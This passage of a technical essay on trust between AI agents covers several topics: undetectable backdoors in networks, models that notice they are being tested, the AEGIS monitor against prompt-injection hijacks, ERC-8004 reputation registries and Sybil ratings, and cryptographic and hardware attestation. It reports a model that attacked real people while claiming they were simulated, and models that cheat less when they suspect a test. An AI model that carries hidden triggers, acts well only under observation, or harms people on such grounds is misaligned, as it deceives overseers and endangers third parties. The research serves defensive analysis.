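The signature backdoor treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. The model checks the signature with a public key stored in it, and if the signature is valid, the backdoor controls the output. A's operator could use the same idea to make A cooperate as usual unless it reads a web page with a long reference number that is a valid signature of the surrounding text. B could run millions of tests without triggering the backdoor, because finding a trigger is as hard as forging a signature. Someone who read the weights might notice the signature check but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

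The random-feature backdoor also stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. The training method starts with random numbers, and the trainer chooses ones that contain a secret pattern but look random to anyone without the key. The trainer does the rest of the training honestly. A proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would therefore be valid but would not reveal the backdoor.

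Neither result proves that a large language model can hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights. The second construction, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof of concept, uses shallow networks whose first layer does not change during training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to deeper networks, but only if the trainer first obfuscates them, which means scrambling their code without changing what they do. B could refuse obfuscated models, although companies also have honest reasons to obfuscate their models.

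Goldwasser and colleagues considered three defences. B could supply the random numbers for training and require a proof that the trainer used them. This takes considerably more computation than ordinary training and doesn't help when the developer also designs the training method. B could train the finished model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build any network so that such training doesn't change it. B could also average the model's answers over slightly altered inputs, but this works only if B knows roughly how much the backdoor needs to change an input.

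In a later reply, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed that B can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly linear function of the inputs, and correct decisions about whether to trust a stranger probably don't follow one.

These backdoors depend on the same kind of assumption as the signatures and proofs B uses elsewhere, so a mathematical breakthrough that weakened those tools could also make some backdoors easier to find.

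### Models that suspect a test

Most models probably have no deliberate backdoor, and B could learn something by testing how A's model behaves in realistic situations. But the model may notice that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

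This could weaken B's evidence considerably. By the earlier formula for random checks, 100 tests without a defection would limit the model's defection rate to about 3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96 of them and always behaves well when it does. B can then learn from only the other four tests how the model behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the limit on its defection rate in those situations rises to 53%.

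Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement made little difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). The experiment used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

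Anthropic's own tests point the same way but leave the size of the effect unclear. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

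Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failed test is a good reason for B not to deal with A, and a stronger reason than a pass would be for B to trust A.

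### Limiting what the agent can do

The wrapper around A's budget worked without anyone predicting what the model would propose. B could apply the same idea to more of A's actions. Allen and colleagues distinguish limits that prevent an action, such as spending caps, from circuit breakers, which suspend an agent after it does something unusual. The difference matters on a blockchain, where nobody can reverse a completed payment.

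*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that works mostly like a circuit breaker. It is designed for research computing clusters, where a prompt injection in a shared file could hijack an agent. A hijacked agent's credentials stay valid, so AEGIS checks the agent's actions instead, which the paper calls behavioural attestation.

AEGIS gives each agent a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use, and how much data it may send. A monitor in the operating system records when the agent opens files, connects to the network or starts other programs. The monitor sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, block its access to shared files, pause it, or stop it and revoke its credentials. The verifier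 also compares agents with one another, because one agent may leave stolen data in a shared folder for another to send out.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks: instructions in shared project files, instructions in a temporary folder shared with another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. The researchers started each attack halfway between two reports, so an attack that began just after a report could run for about twice as long before being detected. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time.

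A half-second delay in detection still gives an attack time to do damage. Before detection, the attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes at the median, more than the 32 bytes in a 256-bit private key. Shorter intervals between reports reduce the delay, but AEGIS would have to block the first harmful action before it happens, not detect it afterward.

The evidence on accuracy is limited too. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions. Even if these six were a random sample, up to 39% of real workflows could trigger a false alarm, at 95% confidence. In a separate simulation, Li and colleagues removed four specialised checks one at a time, and AEGIS missed one of the four attacks each time. A profile that restricted only file paths caught none of them. The checks overlapped more in the tests on real hardware, but an attack that nobody anticipated might well get through.

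AEGIS also assumes that the operating system's kernel, the monitor and the job scheduler are trustworthy. On a research cluster, the institution that wants protection controls all three. But if A's operator controls them, B learns very little from a clean report. The two agents would need a host they both trust, or A would have to run the monitor inside a TEE and include it in the measurement.

The profile is another root of trust. Li and colleagues acknowledge that something counts as a violation only if the profile forbids it. A language model can draft the profile from a description of the agent's task, but Li and colleagues recommend human review when the stakes are high.

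B can therefore use such limits when it can specify in advance what A must not do, such as overspend a budget or copy a private file. They are much less useful in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where either cooperating or defecting can be legitimate. A profile that always forbade defection would turn A into CooperateBot, which any dishonest agent could exploit. A would need a rule that permits defection only against agents that would defect themselves, and enforcing that rule would again require predicting what B will do.

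## Reputation among agents: the ERC-8004 registries

B could also look at how A has treated others instead of inspecting A's program and machine. If A expects to deal with B again, or with agents who will hear what it did to B, cheating now loses A business later. B then relies on A's interest in keeping a good record.

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each uses permanent punishment, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round compared with the current one. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. If A always cooperates, it gets

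2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

If A defects now, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good for A as defecting when δ is one half or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 to A and defecting is worth 12. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so A defects.

Agents in an open market may never meet the same partner twice, so an agent that is cheated has to rely on others to punish the cheater. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large group whose members meet at random each round and can see everyone's past moves. After each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them. (The payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1, each one point lower than those used here, so the incentives are the same.) If names are permanent, a simple rule is enough to sustain cooperation.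 Each agent cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule last round, and defects against anyone who broke it. Everyone then cooperates, apart from occasional mistakes and the punishments that follow them.

### Free new names

The rule fails if A can get a new name for nothing. A can defect, drop its name and return as a newcomer, and everybody cooperates with newcomers. By repeating this, A gets 3 in every round, while honest agents get 2 or less.

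The group could threaten that everyone will defect forever if any agent ever defects. This removes the incentive to cheat, but a single mistake would end cooperation. In a market of 1,000 agents that each make a mistake once in 1,000 rounds, that would probably happen within the first few rounds.

In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers cooperate with established agents, who sometimes defect in return. To deter cheating, A must lose at least as much by starting over as the 1 point it gained by cheating. A newcomer whose partner defects gets 0 instead of 2, so if agents usually stay for many rounds, established agents have to defect against newcomers about half the time. The newcomer then loses 1 point on average and the established agent gains half a point, which leaves a net loss of about half a point per arrival. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no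 equilibrium does substantially better. Half a point is little over hundreds of rounds, but it is lost only because nobody can tell honest newcomers from returning cheats.

An entry fee has the same effect without the defections, but it is hard to set when operators differ in wealth. Suppose agents stay for ten rounds on average, and a rich operator minds losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as a poor one. A fee that outweighs the rich operator's 1-point gain from cheating must then cost the poor operator at least 100 points. The poor operator gains only about 10 points from ten rounds of cooperation, so it stays away.

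Friedman and Resnick preferred a system in which an intermediary gives each person at most one name per market, and participants defect against anyone without such a name. The intermediary can sign the name without seeing it, so it doesn't learn who uses which name, but it must recognise anyone who applies twice. For AI agents, the applicant would have to be the operator, because anyone who copies an agent's files can create as many applicants as they like.

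The cost of a new identity is therefore a root of trust. B can read A's record but can't tell from it how many other names A's operator has, or what the operator would lose by abandoning this one.

### Three registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, describe its purpose as letting agents from different organisations find and choose one another without existing trust. According to Singh (2026), its authors come from the crypto wallet company MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and the crypto exchange Coinbase. The first contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. The standard defines three registries:

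- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number in the form of a token, which its owner can sell. The token links to a file that describes the agent and its services.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and an optional link to evidence such as a payment. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but any other account can, even if it has never dealt with the agent.
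- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as a repeat of the computation by someone who has put down a deposit, a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation.

De Rossi and colleagues intended the strength of the check to match the value at risk, from low for ordering a pizza to high for a medical diagnosis. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working Validation Registry on the three blockchains it studied up to 13 May 2026, so in practice agents had only the ratings.

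Because the ratings belong to the token, a buyer of the token also gets the seller's record. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which this helps, because owners who can sell a good name keep behaving well until they leave. But it also means that someone other than A may have earned A's ratings. B can see a token sale on the blockchain, but not whether the seller has instead handed over the private key to its account.

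### What the ratings contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings in all.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
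| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registered agents were placeholders. One template description, for a trading agent, accounted for 49,187 of them.

Even honest ratings would be hard to combine, because the standard sets no scale. Some reviewers on Base entered revenue in dollars, with values up to almost 5,000. On Ethereum, some ratings labelled "review" were out of 5 and others out of 100.

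The registry's own summary function returns a plain average, which a single rating can move anywhere. If an agent has n ratings with average m, one new rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

changes the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. B could ignore values outside 0 to 100, but an attacker can still submit several ratings of 100. Raising the average from m to τ then takes n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) of them. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost less than 3 cents on Base. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed just one.

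The standard warns that an average over all reviewers is easy to manipulate, and it calls for B to choose whose ratings to count. Deciding which reviewers to trust is hardly easier for B than deciding whether to trust A.

At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no record of a payment or a task that would help show the reviewer had really dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers made no transfers during the study period of the kind used by x402, a common payment protocol for agents. Some may have paid another way or used a free service, but B can't verify that.

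### Reviewers with the same first funder

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party controls but presents as independent. A new blockchain account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so another account usually has to send it some. To look for Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the first account that had funded it, then to the first account that had funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, including across blockchains.

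The flagged reviewers share a source of money, which suggests but doesn't prove that one person controls them. A crypto exchange pays thousands of unrelated customers, often from an ordinary account rather than a smart contract. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders but describe no similar exclusion for exchanges. A company that sets up wallets for its users would also make them look like one group. The paper's abstract attributes coordinated Sybil behaviour to the flagged reviewers, but the method only identifies candidates.

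The few ratings that cite payments give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 ratings did so, and the method flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that anyone can fill in the payment field with arbitrary data. But 669 of the 770 contain a payment code that matches a real transfer, nearly always to a shared escrow account. B can't tell from the funding data whether Sybil operators were paying for their own services or the method flagged a fair number of genuine customers.

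The method can also miss Sybils. An operator could probably avoid the flag by funding each wallet from a different exchange or by funding them through a contract. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 were never active again. This is a clear case, but the 90.6% figure leaves it out because the first funder was a contract.

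Behaviour gives better evidence of coordination for some of the flagged groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of the total, and 73.2% of those were exactly 70. That looks automated, although the purpose is unclear. Among agents that kept some ratings after the removal, the median displayed score had been 11 points too high on Ethereum but 9.1 points too low on BNB Smart Chain. Self-promotion is therefore an unlikely motive on BNB Smart Chain, since people promoting their own agents would want to raise their scores.

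B needs independent opinions, but on two of the three blockchains, more than 90% of ratings came from accounts that may not be independent. B can recognize this problem without deciding whether the flagged reviewers were dishonest.

### Which reputation scores resist Sybils

A market could try to make identities scarce by testing each account's resources, for example with a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer an hour to solve. An operator with 100 computers could still pass as 100 agents, and one with a single computer could pass as 24 in a day unless the market tests everyone at the same time. Douceur shows in *The Sybil Attack* that without a logically centralised authority, one operator can always pose as many agents, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination.

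A certifier that gives each party exactly one identity would solve the problem completely, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, and find and revoke stolen identities. This is slow and expensive for a market where software can register thousands of agents in a day.

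Without a certifier, B could look for a reputation formula that extra identities can't influence. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric formula works. A formula is symmetric if relabelling the accounts leaves their reputations unchanged, so that only the pattern of ratings matters (Traupman, *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*). Suppose such a formula ranks agent C highest. An attacker can create a copy of every account and repeat every rating among the copies. The copy of C then has the same pattern of ratings as C, so the formula must give it the same score. An average of all ratings is symmetric, and so is any other global score that treats every account alike.

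Some asymmetric formulas do resist Sybils, as *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) notes in describing Cheng and Friedman's result. These formulas give at least one account a special role. For example, B can score A by how much trust could flow from B's own account to A through the agents B trusts, the agents they trust, and so on. The attacker's copy of the market has no connection to B, so no trust flows to it.

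Under such a measure, adding an account to a route must never increase the trust that passes along it, and splitting an account into several must not increase the total. Maximum flow, which treats trust like water in pipes of limited width, meets both conditions. Stannat and colleagues propose stronger requirements for networks in which agents do work for each other, such as file-sharing networks.

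The choice of starting account is then another root of trust. If B starts from its own account, it relies on its past judgements, but a new agent has none and must rely on someone else's.

### AgentValve: a limit on how much honest agents can lose

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies this idea to payments. In its protocol, a link from one agent to another has a capacity, which is the amount of money the first agent's trust can support. A smart contract lets B pay A only if routes from B to A have enough free capacity, and it reserves that capacity until B reports on the service. A good report frees the capacity and adds a direct link from B to A worth the amount paid. A neutral report only frees the capacity, and a bad report destroys it.

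Suppose A's operator runs many Sybil identities, and only two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from honest agents to them. Every payment from an honest agent to any of these identities must use one or both links, so at most 20 can be at risk at once. The limit stays at 20 even if the operator adds 10,000 identities and connects them to each other with links of capacity 1,000.

If B pays one of these identities 8, then 12 remains available. Another honest agent that tries to pay 15 will find no route. What happens next depends on B's report:

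| B's report | Limit afterwards |
|---|---|
| Bad | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Neutral, or no report before the deadline | 20 |
| Good | 20 + 8 = 28 |

Zhang and colleagues prove the limit mathematically. They also tested it with up to 10,000 added identities, and the possible loss stayed the same. Under two simpler policies, which let agents with more good reports receive larger payments, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of identities.

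The network's first links come from agents called TrustRoots, which the proof assumes are honest. A new seller can pay a TrustRoot a nonrefundable entry fee and receive a link with a capacity equal to the fee, so Sybil identities have to pay for their initial trust unit for unit. A new buyer can make its first purchase through a TrustRoot without any links of its own.

A dishonest TrustRoot could build large links to its own sellers by paying them and reporting good service. New buyers who purchased through it would then be at risk without using either of the two links in the example, so the limit of 20 would no longer cover their losses. The protocol doesn't specify how B can find out whether a TrustRoot is honest.

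The limit also blocks honest transactions. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network from Ethereum transfers between owners of registered agents, generously assuming that every transfer had satisfied the payer. The network had only 1,055 owners, although the registries listed more than 550,000 agents across blockchains by October 2026. They tried 100 payments between connected owners. The network lacked the capacity for 44 of them, and with the loosest limits on routes, the software found routes for 50. In denser simulated networks, it found routes for nearly all payments, so the protocol may become more useful if the market grows.

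Cost is another obstacle. Checking and making a simple payment on Ethereum costs about $0.04 to $0.21, or 13 to 70% of a 30-cent trade.

A hostile buyer can also do damage by paying through honest agents' links and then giving bad reports. To get a link into the honest part of the network, it must first pay an honest seller and report good service. If routes have at most six links, the buyer can destroy at most five dollars of capacity between honest agents for each dollar it has paid them. The attack may cost the buyer less than it paid, since it may have received useful services or a refund.

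### Larger prizes and changed programs

Zhang and colleagues point out that their limit applies to one moment, and that losses over time can exceed it. Suppose A's operator pays an entry fee of 10, then serves ten new buyers honestly for 10 each. The buyers' good reports are genuine and add 100 to A's capacity, so the operator can now take up to 110 in new payments and deliver nothing. If buyers don't notice the fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again and the operator can repeat the fraud.

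The repeated game has the same weakness. At δ = 0.9, defecting in an ordinary round gains A 1 point now and loses it 1 point in every later round, a loss worth 9 points today, so A cooperates. In a deal ten times the usual size, defecting gains 10 points, which is more than the 9 A would lose, so A should defect. A's record would be perfect until then, because cooperating was the better choice in every earlier round.

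Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave. But an operator that plans to shut A down on Friday has no reason to protect A's rating that day, however high it is, unless it can sell the name.

The program behind the record can change too. An ERC-8004 identity stays the same when A's owner replaces its model, prompt or tools, so B may be reading ratings of a program that no longer runs. The registry could instead tie each identity to a hash of the program, as VET does, but A would then lose its record whenever the owner edited a prompt. B could also ask for an attestation report showing that A still runs the program its reviewers dealt with. Even then, the program may never have handled a deal as large as the one B is about to offer.

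## What each scheme assumes, and whether one can replace another

Agent protocols often present these schemes as options to choose from. ERC-8004 (De Rossi and colleagues), for example, lets developers choose between client ratings and several kinds of validation. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six kinds of trust in such protocols, including proof, stake and reputation, and finds that the assumptions behind the protocols remain under-examined. The table lists the assumptions behind six schemes.

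| Scheme | Claim it supports | What B takes for granted | Who could break it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based handshake | Behaviour: the program A displays will cooperate with B | The displayed code is the running code, and the proof system is sound | A's operator | A valid proof, then a defection |
| Supervised construction | Execution: this machine started with this program | The hardware matches its description, the compiler is clean, and no hidden copy matters | Hardware suppliers, toolmakers, A's operator | The joint machine keeps the deal while a hidden copy breaks it |
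| Hardware attestation | Execution: a machine loaded this program | The chip isolates the program, and its signing key is secret | The chip maker, a key thief, anyone who can tamper with the machine | A perfect report about a machine that doesn't exist |
| Cryptographic proof of computation | Execution: this program gave this output on this input | Certain problems are hard, B's checker has no bugs, and the input is true | Whoever finds a mathematical weakness, or A's operator through false inputs | A valid proof of a wrong or misleading output |
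| Audit or test | Behaviour: this program acts as stated | The auditor is competent, and the program acts the same outside the test | The model's trainer, or a developer who repeats the audit until it passes | A clean record until a trigger arrives |
| Reputation | Behaviour: the agent with this name has treated others well | New names are costly, raters are independent, and future trade matters to A | Anyone who can create many accounts, or a buyer of the name | A perfect record until the largest deal |

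Three of the schemes support execution claims and three support behaviour claims, so a developer who uses only one scheme will usually leave one of the two claims unsupported. Reputation is a partial exception, since B can rely on A's interest in keeping a good reputation without knowing which program A runs.

In every row, B's checks still pass if the assumption fails, so B can't detect the failure until A defects. Since B can't use passing checks to tell which assumption to doubt, it would help if B could replace a doubtful assumption with a better one.

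### Three meanings of "replace"

One scheme can replace another in the sense that engineers could use the first to build the second. For example, a machine that attests to its outputs can replace a cryptographic proof for anyone who trusts the machine's chip.

One scheme can also replace another through incentives. If A expects to lose future trade by defecting, it may cooperate even though nobody has read its code. B then gets the behaviour it sought to verify, without any evidence about the code.

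Finally, one scheme can supply evidence for another. An inspection of a data centre gives B a reason to believe the attestation reports that come from it. B still needs attestation and now relies on the inspectors as well as the chip, but it has better grounds for relying on the chip.

### Building one setup from another

Cryptographers have the most exact results about building one scheme from another. They study what two parties who distrust each other must take as given before they can compute anything together, which they call setup assumptions. Their usual test case is commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. A puts a value inside and can't change it afterwards, and B can't read it until A opens the envelope.

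Agents need commitments when they have to move simultaneously over a network. In the coin toss that Dai discussed, each agent picks 0 or 1, and A gets the item if the sum is even. The agents could exchange commitments to their numbers and then open them. But under some commitment schemes, B could turn A's commitment into a commitment to the opposite number, without knowing either number. Once A opens its commitment, B can open its own. The sum is then always 1, so B always wins.

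A security proof that considers only one run of one protocol can miss such attacks. A universally composable protocol stays secure whatever other protocols run alongside it. The definition compares the real protocol with an ideal version in which an incorruptible third party holds the envelopes. For every attack on the real protocol, there must be a program, called a simulator, that achieves the same effect against the ideal version, so that no outside observer who interacts with the two versions can tell them apart.

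Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* (2001) that two parties can't make a universally composable commitment without any setup. When an attacker sends a commitment, the simulator has to tell the ideal third party the committed value, so it must extract that value from the attacker's messages. Without setup, the simulator has no tools that an honest receiver lacks, so if it can extract the value, the receiver can too, and the commitment doesn't hide the value.

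The proof no longer works if both parties have a common reference string, a public string that someone has drawn at random in an agreed way. The simulator in the security proof draws the string itself, so it can plant a trapdoor that opens envelopes. Nobody should have this trapdoor in real use.

Several other setups also make composable commitments possible. The list draws on Canetti, in *Treading the Impossible*, a survey of such assumptions.

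| Setup | What it provides | On whom or what the parties rely |
|---|---|---|
| Common reference string | A public random string | Whoever drew it, who might have kept a trapdoor |
| Key registration | Public keys whose owners know the matching private keys | The registrar |
| Signature cards | Cards that sign messages and never reveal their keys | The maker and issuer of the cards |
| Tamper-proof tokens | Sealed devices that the parties program and hand over | Each party on its own choice of device |
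| Timing limits | Bounds on message delays and on how far clocks drift apart | The network and the clocks |
| Helper servers | Outside servers that take part in the protocol | A majority of the servers |

Katz introduced the tokens in *Universally Composable Multi-Party Computation Using Tamper-Proof Hardware* to replace a trusted party with a physical assumption. A seals a program in a device and gives it to B, who can use the device but not look inside. Only A relies on the seal, which protects A's secrets. B needs no guarantee about what the device does, so each party can choose its own vendor without the other's approval. In attestation, by contrast, B has to trust a chip that A's operator chose.

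Katz also points out that a laboratory could show that a vendor's devices are not tamper-proof. By contrast, it seems impossible to prove that the author of a reference string kept the trapdoor. But the devices require secure delivery and secure communication channels, and A must be unable to send messages to its device once B has it.

Rosulek's *Universal Composability from Essentially Any Trusted Setup* proves that almost every two-party setup is either useless or sufficient for every joint computation, and argues that the exceptions are highly unnatural. The proof assumes that oblivious transfer, a standard cryptographic tool, exists. The test for a setup involves a go-between connected to two separate copies of it, with A at the far end of one and B at the far end of the other. The setup is useless if the go-between can make the two copies behave like one. An ordinary message channel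 is useless in this sense because the go-between can forward every message. A shared random string is not useless, because the two copies produce different strings and the go-between can't make them match.

A designer can therefore replace a reference string with tokens or timing limits and still compute the same things. This changes whom or what the parties rely on, which may be a large practical improvement, but it doesn't remove the need to rely on something.

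Identity is a particularly hard assumption to remove. Canetti's survey notes that even authenticated communication, in which the recipient knows who sent a message, is impossible without setup such as a public registry that links keys to names. In *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions*, Canetti, Lin and Pass avoid all other trusted infrastructure by accepting a weaker definition of composable security, but their protocols still need authenticated communication.

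Such a joint computation could replace Dai's construction service. Each agent would enter its program as a secret input, and the computation would let the programs analyse each other and then output both moves. B would know that the program A entered had chosen A's move, without seeing the program. The guarantee covers only the output, so it protects B if the output is the move itself, such as a signed payment, but not if A's operator can still decide whether to carry out the move.

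### What an attested processor adds

*Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) works out what attested processors could do if they functioned perfectly. In its model, a chip runs a program in isolation, keeps the program's state between runs, and signs the program together with its output. All users and protocols rely on the same manufacturer's key.

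Such a chip makes stateful obfuscation possible, which cryptography alone can't do. A can give B a program that B can run but not read, and the program keeps a secret memory of earlier runs. For example, a hospital database could answer statistical queries until it has used up a privacy budget, then refuse to answer. Software alone can't enforce this limit because B could save a copy of the program before the first query and restart from it. The same ability would let an auditor in an enclave enforce a lifetime limit on questions about A's code.

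In composable two-party computation, A and B compute a joint result from secret inputs. They can compute any function this way if both have an attested processor. If only one does, this is impossible without further setup, which is surprising because that processor seems able to serve as the trusted third party.

Part of the difficulty is deniability. If A has a chip and B doesn't, B can use A's signed messages to convince an outsider that someone with a genuine chip took part. In the ideal version, B would have no such evidence. If B also has a chip, and the signatures don't reveal which chip made them, B could have made the messages itself, so they prove nothing about A.

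The other difficulty, which resembles the one with commitments, is that the simulator has to extract a dishonest party's secret input. If the party has a chip, it must enter its input there, where the simulator can see it. A party without a chip never does this, so the simulator can't extract its input this way.

Pass and colleagues solve both problems by adding a trusted party that publishes a string and issues a personal key to any participant who asks. Honest participants never ask, but the simulator can use the keys of dishonest ones. The chip maker could run this service, and the parties would then rely on it for that too.

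One-sided attestation can still be useful to agents despite the impossibility result. B can verify A's report without having a chip, and may want evidence it can show to others, because a signed record makes a complaint about A more credible. The two-chip protocol also requires reports that don't identify the chip, while TEE Anchor and limits on the number of agents per chip require reports that do. A market may therefore be unable to offer both deniable bargaining and reliable identities.

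#### Fairness and trusted clocks

Two agents that compute a result together also need to receive it at about the same time. Suppose the result is a contract with both signatures. If A receives it first, A's operator can cut the connection and decide later whether to use the contract, while B has nothing.

Pass and colleagues prove that attested processors can't in general prevent one agent from learning the result and denying it to the other, unless the processors have clocks that their operators can't change. If both agents have processors with such clocks, the enclaves can compute the result and withhold it from their owners until a set time. Each enclave is initially set to release the result after a very long delay, and it halves the delay each time it receives a confirmation from the other.

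Suppose the release time starts at 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. After 20 confirmations each way, it falls to one second. If A's operator cuts the connection when A's enclave has received ten confirmations and B's has received nine, A gets the result after 1,024 seconds (17 minutes) and B after 2,048 seconds (34 minutes). B never waits more than twice as long as A.

A clock on one side isn't enough for every task. If A has no such clock and the protocol only requires it to wait, A can run the rest of its own program immediately, as if the time had passed. One clock is enough for a fair coin toss, given the additional setup. The enclave on A's machine sends the coin to B one round before showing it to A. If nothing arrives, B tosses its own coin. A can still interrupt the protocol, but only before it knows the outcome.

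#### Real chips and the ideal one

Pass and colleagues don't claim that any existing processor matches their model. In *AGATE*, Martinico and Kohlweiss doubt that real TEEs can meet the model's guarantees, given the many attacks on them. They cite a protocol that is secure with an ideal chip but can leak secrets if the operator restores an enclave to an earlier state. Such a rollback attack would also refill the hospital's privacy budget.

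Martinico and Kohlweiss show how to make up for some of these weaknesses. A TEE that is vulnerable to rollback can replace one that isn't if it is combined with a suitable protocol and trusted storage that the operator can't roll back.

An enclave can still be useful if it leaks everything except the manufacturer's signing key. Pass and colleagues show that two parties who each have such an enclave can make composable commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The TEE.fail attack was so damaging because it extracted a signing key, which even these weaker enclaves must keep secret.

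### Doing the same job through incentives

Inspecting an agent and dealing with it repeatedly are exactly equivalent ways to obtain cooperation in one case, described in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). A hypothetical device has both agents' source code and, before they move, shows them a simulation of themselves playing the same game.

If agents watch only a single simulation, both defect, because they know that they are real and that their moves can no longer influence the other agent. In the recursive version, the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, as do the agents in that simulation, and so on. Each time, there is a small probability p that the device doesn't start another simulation, which eventually ends the chain. An agent that has seen a few simulations can't tell whether it is real or in a simulation that others are watching.

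Let uₖ be A's payoff from the moves that the agents make after watching k simulations. Only the real agents' moves count, and the real agents watch exactly k simulations with probability p(1 − p)ᵏ. A's expected payoff is therefore

p·u₀ + p(1 − p)·u₁ + p(1 − p)²·u₂ + …

In a repeated game where each round has weight δ compared with the one before, A's average payoff is

(1 − δ)·u₀ + (1 − δ)δ·u₁ + (1 − δ)δ²·u₂ + …

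The two sums are equal when δ = 1 − p. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and agents in each later round can see everything that happened before.

Suppose p is 0.1 and both agents use permanent punishment, so each defects if it has seen the other defect in any simulation. Cooperation then gives A 2 points. If A always defects, it gets 3 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average. In the repeated game with δ = 0.9, the totals were ten times as large, at 20 and 12. Cooperation is stable here as long as p is at most one half, which corresponds to the repeated game's condition that δ be at least one half.

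Because of the equivalence, the drawbacks of repeated games carry over too. Kovarik and colleagues note that an agent could threaten punishment to extort an unfair deal, for example by demanding that the other agent accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

A market without lasting identities could in principle use joint simulation instead of reputation. It would need the agents' real source code and simulations that they can't recognise. Such simulations may be difficult to build, since recent language models often suspect they are being tested. An agent that recognised the simulations could cooperate in all of them and defect in reality.

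Dai's equivalence between merging and reading each other's code is another of this kind, although the two methods depend on different people and equipment.

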